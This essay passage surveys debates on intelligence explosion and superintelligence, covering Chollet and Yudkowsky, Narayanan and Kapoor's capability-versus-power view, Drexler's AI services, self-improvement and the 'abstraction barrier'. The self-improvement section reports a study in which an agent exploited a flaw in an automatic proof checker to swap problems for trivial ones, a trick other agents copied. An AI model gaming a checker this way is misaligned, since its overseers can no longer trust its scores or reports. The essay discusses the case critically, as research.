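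Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. Human Go players learn from many centuries of recorded games and teaching, but AlphaGo Zero received only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a future system could not overtake people at reasoning and science in the same way.

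However, Go has exact rules, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who has won. Few scientific problems have all these advantages. The program did not need human knowledge of Go strategy, but DeepMind's engineers relied on a great deal of accumulated knowledge about chips and neural networks to build it. Skill learned by self-play can also have large gaps. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program trained this way, using an encircling tactic that another program had discovered.

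The example refutes a strong version of Chollet's second premise, that a machine could never surpass a body of human knowledge without first absorbing it. How often machines can do this outside games depends on how many other problems provide feedback as fast and clear.

### Slow speech, fast machines

Yudkowsky also disputed the premise that no single AI could outdo civilisation at designing AI. He argued that groups of people combine their brainpower poorly, citing Kasparov's chess win against the World, and blamed the slowness of human speech. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second. A 100-gigabit network cable carries some 2.6 billion times as much, and machines, unlike people, can also copy what they have learned directly.

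More bandwidth does not guarantee better cooperation. In the trials of group orders, the agents received the messages, but many acted before reading them. Copying learned parameters avoids that problem, though the copies then contain the same information and have less to exchange.

Chollet had written that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers ran at the same speed. He guessed that progress would be about 50 times as fast, which would fit a year's work into a week. The answer varies widely under the models of research effort described earlier. If thinking and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, effort rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times. If thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, effort less than doubles. Chollet's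 fourth premise holds only if AI research is close to the second case, and he gave no evidence that it is.

### Is progress linear?

Chollet's claim of linear progress is his weakest. He said that no complex real-world system grows by a constant percentage, and Yudkowsky replied that world economic output clearly refutes this. Output has grown roughly fifteenfold since 1950. If it had kept rising by the same amount each year as in the early 1950s, it would have grown less than fivefold.

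Yudkowsky broadly agreed, though, that scientific progress has looked linear in recent decades, and he blamed human bureaucracy. The falling productivity of researchers suggests another explanation, that each gain now takes more people and money. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the units, since a steady doubling of the transistors on a chip is exponential when measured in transistors but linear when measured in doublings.

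An explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise, so the growth of economic output at a constant percentage refutes Chollet's premise but not his conclusion. The growth rate of output did rise over the long run, from well under 0.1 per cent a year in ancient times to several per cent in the twentieth century, but it has not risen since the 1970s.

Both men accept that real systems meet limits, but Yudkowsky objects to inferring that those limits are low. He wrote that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't help anyone standing near it. His objection is sound, but the absence of a known limit is also no evidence that the limit is high.

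### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Chollet's view that human ability depends mostly on knowledge and tools. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they replace "intelligence" with two ideas: capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A capable system gains power only when people give it access to money, machinery or authority. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology.

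Narayanan and Kapoor's case runs as follows.

1. In most tasks, people fall short because they lack knowledge or tools, and better brains would add little.
2. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also raises what people with AI can do.
3. Few tasks resemble chess, where more calculation gives a machine a decisive lead.
4. AI changes the world only when people deploy it, which takes decades and which people can control.

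They conclude that people using AI can keep pace with AI acting alone, and that human labour will still be needed. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, Narayanan calls this combination of people and AI "co-superintelligence". He argues that people today would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past because of their learning and tools.

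**How many tasks are like chess?** In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. People are limited in chess by how well they can calculate, in writing, he thinks, by the task itself, and in medical research by missing knowledge. A new treatment may need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years. No amount of computing can forecast the exact weather a year ahead.

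The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for skills such as making the most accurate possible forecasts, so there is no reason to expect human performance to be near the maximum. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained teams with simple software, not unaided brains. They believe such teams can already extract almost all the useful information from the available data. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

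Nobody can calculate in advance how predictable an election is, so only contests between such teams and AI can show how close people already are to the limit.

**Does better AI always help the person using it?** A person can do at least as well as an AI by accepting its answers, but then the person contributes nothing. In chess, human partners stopped adding much after about twenty years. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* explains the general worry by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brains, but it is hard to see what work they would move to if machines took over that too.

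Narayanan expects people to steer. When engines replaced oars, rowers lost their jobs, but large ships came to need many specialists to decide where to go and how. He expects AI to take over tasks where a computer can check the result, and people to concentrate on evaluation and judgement. This argument holds only while machines remain poor at judging, so it depends on a claim about their capability rather than their power. It is also partly a hope, since Narayanan considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian even if the systems are well behaved, and he and Kapoor describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

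Narayanan expects deploying AI to require changes like those factory owners made when they reorganised their buildings around electric motors, which took about 40 years. He also argues that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. His team tested models that three companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70 per cent accuracy always succeeds at the same 70 tasks in 100, its owner can safely give it those tasks. If it instead has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, it will complete ten in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

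Self-improvement is the most serious challenge to this account. Narayanan treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. Building self-improving AI would not speed up a clinical trial. But he and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself, and METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the change. The distinction between capability and power still holds, since even a very capable system needs access to the world. Whether people will keep control of that access is a political question that can't be answered from the history of tools.

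### Intelligence as a social product

Evans and colleagues also hold that intelligence belongs to societies, but for that reason they expect another intelligence explosion. They argue that if every earlier leap came from a new form of collective thinking, the next will come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. They compare the explosion's growth to that of a city.

Evans and his co-authors' newest evidence comes from inside single models. When reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work on a hard problem, their written steps often read like a debate between voices that question and correct one another. They call this a "society of thought". Developers had not trained the models to debate this way. Rewarding the models only for right answers made the debates more common, and strengthening the conversational style improved accuracy.

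This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it fits their conclusion less well. The voices all come from one network, so a single system can apparently get much of the benefit of a society. Yudkowsky had told Chollet that it makes little practical difference whether people describe a machine as one agent or a hundred, as long as it acts coherently. Separate agents have often done worse than one agent on tasks that were hard to divide.

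Evans and colleagues are more persuasive about institutions. A courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are defined roles that different people can fill. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, including AI systems that audit other AI systems. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also object to AGI forecasts that treat human institutions as impurities that the technology will remove.

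If people owe their abilities mainly to culture, as the social view holds, then a machine that can acquire culture may not need a better brain than theirs. A language model already reads about a thousand lifetimes' worth of text, but it misses the large part of culture that nobody writes down, such as how a surgeon judges the tension in a stitch or how an office really makes decisions. Narayanan similarly argues in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Chollet's second premise therefore identifies what a machine would have to learn, but does not show that a machine cannot learn it.

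### Services and the global brain

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a way to reach general capability without building a general agent. In his account, companies develop AI services for particular tasks, such as translating text or designing circuits. Developing these services also consists of tasks, so companies automate that too. Once a service can quickly produce a new service for any task, the collection can do anything a general intelligence could. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". It speeds up AI research without any single machine rewriting itself.

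Critics objected that a single system that understands many tasks may do each of them better, because what it learns in one area helps in another. Since 2019, developers have largely trained a few broad models instead of thousands of narrow ones. But they sell those models as services, and agents now use search engines, calculators and other models for parts of a job. Drexler therefore predicted how people would use AI more accurately than how they would build it.

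The idea of a global brain also counts people as components. H. G. Wells wrote of a "world brain" in the 1930s, and since the 1990s the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has developed the comparison in detail, likening people and computers to nerve cells and the links between web pages to the connections between those cells. He and Johan Bollen built a network of 150 common English nouns in which links grew stronger as visitors followed them. The links gradually came to resemble the associations that people make between words.

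The experiment shows that a network can learn from its users without anyone designing the result. But a brain also directs a body towards goals, and the internet has no comparable way to choose among its users' conflicting aims. The global brain is also hard to test as a superintelligence, because Genewein and colleagues' standard compares a system with large groups of people, and this system already contains nearly everyone.

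### When does a set of tools become general?

The coin-flipping example helps answer whether organised narrow tools can amount to general intelligence. Three narrow predictors start with equal weights. One always gives heads a probability of 7 per cent, another 50 per cent and the other 73 per cent. After each flip, each predictor's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the result. After seven heads in ten flips, the 73 per cent predictor has 69 per cent of the total weight, the 50 per cent predictor has 31 per cent, and the 7 per cent predictor has almost none. Their weighted average gives heads a probability of 66 per cent.

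This collection can adapt, though none of its members can. If it included a predictor for every possible bias, it would be exactly Laplace's rule. It would still fail to predict a coin that alternates between heads and tails, because no member represents that pattern. Adding a predictor for every possible computer program, with more initial weight for shorter programs, would produce Solomonoff induction, which can learn any pattern that a program can generate. Nobody can run it, because it would take unlimited computation, but it shows that a collection of narrow methods can in principle be as general as any other method.

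A system's generality comes from the range of its tools and from a rule for learning which of them to trust. A smartphone has hundreds of narrow tools but no such rule, so its owner has to supply one, which makes the phone an example of augmentation. An AI agent supplies much of the rule itself when it chooses and combines its tools and writes a new one if none fits.

Real tasks also require using tools in the right order. A five-step job with 100 available tools has ten billion possible sequences, so a system that tried them at random would be useless. A fair test of general intelligence is therefore to give the collection of tools a task that nobody foresaw, with no person to choose among them. Civilisation without people fails this test, however good its machines are. Current agents are general to the extent that they can handle jobs their developers never planned for.

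### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues separate three ways in which AI could improve AI, and match each with a process in human history.

| Kind | What improves | Human counterpart | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | The design: code, training methods, chips | Changes in genes | Programs that search for better algorithms |
| Memetic | The accumulated record: proofs, software, notes, training data | Culture | AlphaZero, which learned from its own games |
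| Cooperative | The division of labour | Specialised trades | Teams of agents |

Culture and the division of labour explain almost all of the history of tools, because human genes changed too slowly to matter. These two processes can reinforce each other. Genewein and his co-authors remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm for a living, even with every relevant textbook at hand. Specialisation freed his time, and textbooks then included his results.

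Machines can add the genetic kind, which is the strongest reason to doubt Chollet's claim that AI will not change the loop's pace. So far the direct gains have been modest. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, sped up one component of the training software for Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

Improvement through records is probably further along. A model can use extra computation on a hard problem, and developers can train the next model on the best results. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way while its basic design stayed fixed. Cooperation is the least developed, because most agents in a team are copies of one model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues think today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel, not from real specialisation.

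All three need a reliable way to tell better from worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the automatic checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The agents had passed on and reused a technique, as any culture does, and it made their mathematics worse. Such a loop accumulates whatever scores well, so it produces general ability only if the scores measure general ability, and nobody yet knows how to design a test that does this for systems that surpass people.

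### The abstraction barrier

Even with good tests, a system trained on human writing might be unable to go beyond human ideas. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this the "abstraction barrier". His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Language models learn from symbols that people created to describe their experience.
2. Only an agent that experiences the world can discover a basic new concept, because somebody has to connect the symbols with physical reality.
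3. Computation alone is not experience.

If so, models can recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot add to them. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question. They note that large groups of AI systems might still outperform groups of people even if each system levelled off near human ability.

Mathematics has counterexamples to the second premise, at least if it means that new concepts need new observations. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4 it gives

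x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

which looked meaningless, because no number they knew had a negative square. Rafael Bombelli treated √−1 as if it were a number and followed the ordinary rules. He found that 2 + √−1, multiplied by itself twice, gives 2 + √−121. The formula then becomes (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1), which is 4, and 4 does solve the equation. Complex numbers, now basic to physics, came from working with existing symbols, not from observing anything.

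A defender of the barrier could reply that Bombelli was a conscious person who gave the symbols their meaning. But if a conscious person must supply the meaning, no result from a machine could count against the hypothesis, and it can no longer be used to predict what machines can do.

Games provide a more direct test. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing itself, without any human games, for ideas that did not appear in human play. They turned these ideas into practice positions for four top grandmasters, and all four then did better on new examples. AlphaZero had formed concepts that were both new and useful to people. The barrier, however, concerns systems that learn mainly from human writing.

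### A library that stops before Newton

Genewein and colleagues argue for the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the only science in that text is pre-Newtonian. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

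They are surely right about that, but the example combines missing concepts with missing observations. Consider gravitation. Johannes Kepler had published the rule that the square of a planet's year, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r³. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens published the laws of circular motion, which imply that a body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at

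acceleration = 4π²r ÷ T²

Replacing T² with a multiple of r³ shows that the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Several of Newton's contemporaries suspected this inverse-square law before he published the *Principia* in 1687. A model with access to the same books might well find this law too, though Newton's idea that one force governs both planets and falling apples was a larger step.

No one in 1687, when the *Principia* was published, could have worked out electromagnetism by thinking alone, however intelligent they were, because it depended on later events such as Alessandro Volta's invention of the battery in 1800 and Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that a current moves a compass needle. Physicists needed 228 years of experiments and mathematics to get from the *Principia* to general relativity.

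Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test: could a system with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s produce general relativity? In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have begun to build models suited to this test, including one trained only on text from before 1914. But these models have just four billion parameters and learned from 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Llama 3's training text, so their failure would prove very little.

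Two smaller studies tested whether neural networks discover the idea of force. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of real motions in the solar system. A second program then turned what the network had learned into a formula, which was Newton's law of gravitation. But the researchers had built Newton's other laws of motion into the network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a more ordinary model on simulated orbits without building in those laws. It predicted the planets' positions very well, but when they adapted it to calculate forces, it produced nonsensical laws that varied from one sample to another.

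A model can therefore predict well without the concept a physicist would use, which supports a weak version of the barrier. Vafa's model was small and could not run experiments or examine why its predictions worked, so the study does not show that a larger system with those abilities would fail.

Genewein and colleagues also describe an "embodied bottleneck". A machine could propose new physical laws very quickly, but somebody would still have to test them in the physical world, and faster reasoning would not speed up chemical reactions or the growth of organisms. This would limit the pace of discovery even if there is no abstraction barrier.

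### New answers in mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it separates the ability to think of something new from the ability to test it. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with a quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid.

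Another is a proof, written in Lean, of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computing. The conjecture concerns computers that can learn about their input only by querying one piece of it at a time. It implies that, for most inputs, an ordinary computer can approximate a quantum computer's answers without making vastly more queries.

These results show that models trained on human work can do more than repeat what people already know, since nobody had proved either statement before. But the results may be due mostly to superhuman speed and memory, which let AI search on a scale that people cannot. OpenAI used a large group of agents for the Navier–Stokes proof, and in another project its AI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean.

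A proof can also be new without containing a new concept. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including its proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two of these categories. The Navier–Stokes and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs fit that description because people had already posed both questions and defined all the terms in them.

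John Milnor's discovery of "exotic" spheres in 1956 shows how hard it is to draw this line when a result is new. Milnor found seven-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, meaning that each can be stretched into the sphere without tearing, but not without creating a crease somewhere. He was using established methods and at first thought he had disproved a different conjecture. His example became a new concept only when he understood that it was a sphere with an unfamiliar kind of smoothness, and it then changed the field. If mathematicians start using an idea from one of the AI proofs to solve other problems, or if a model poses a question that people find worth pursuing, that would count against the abstraction barrier in a way that no single solved problem can.
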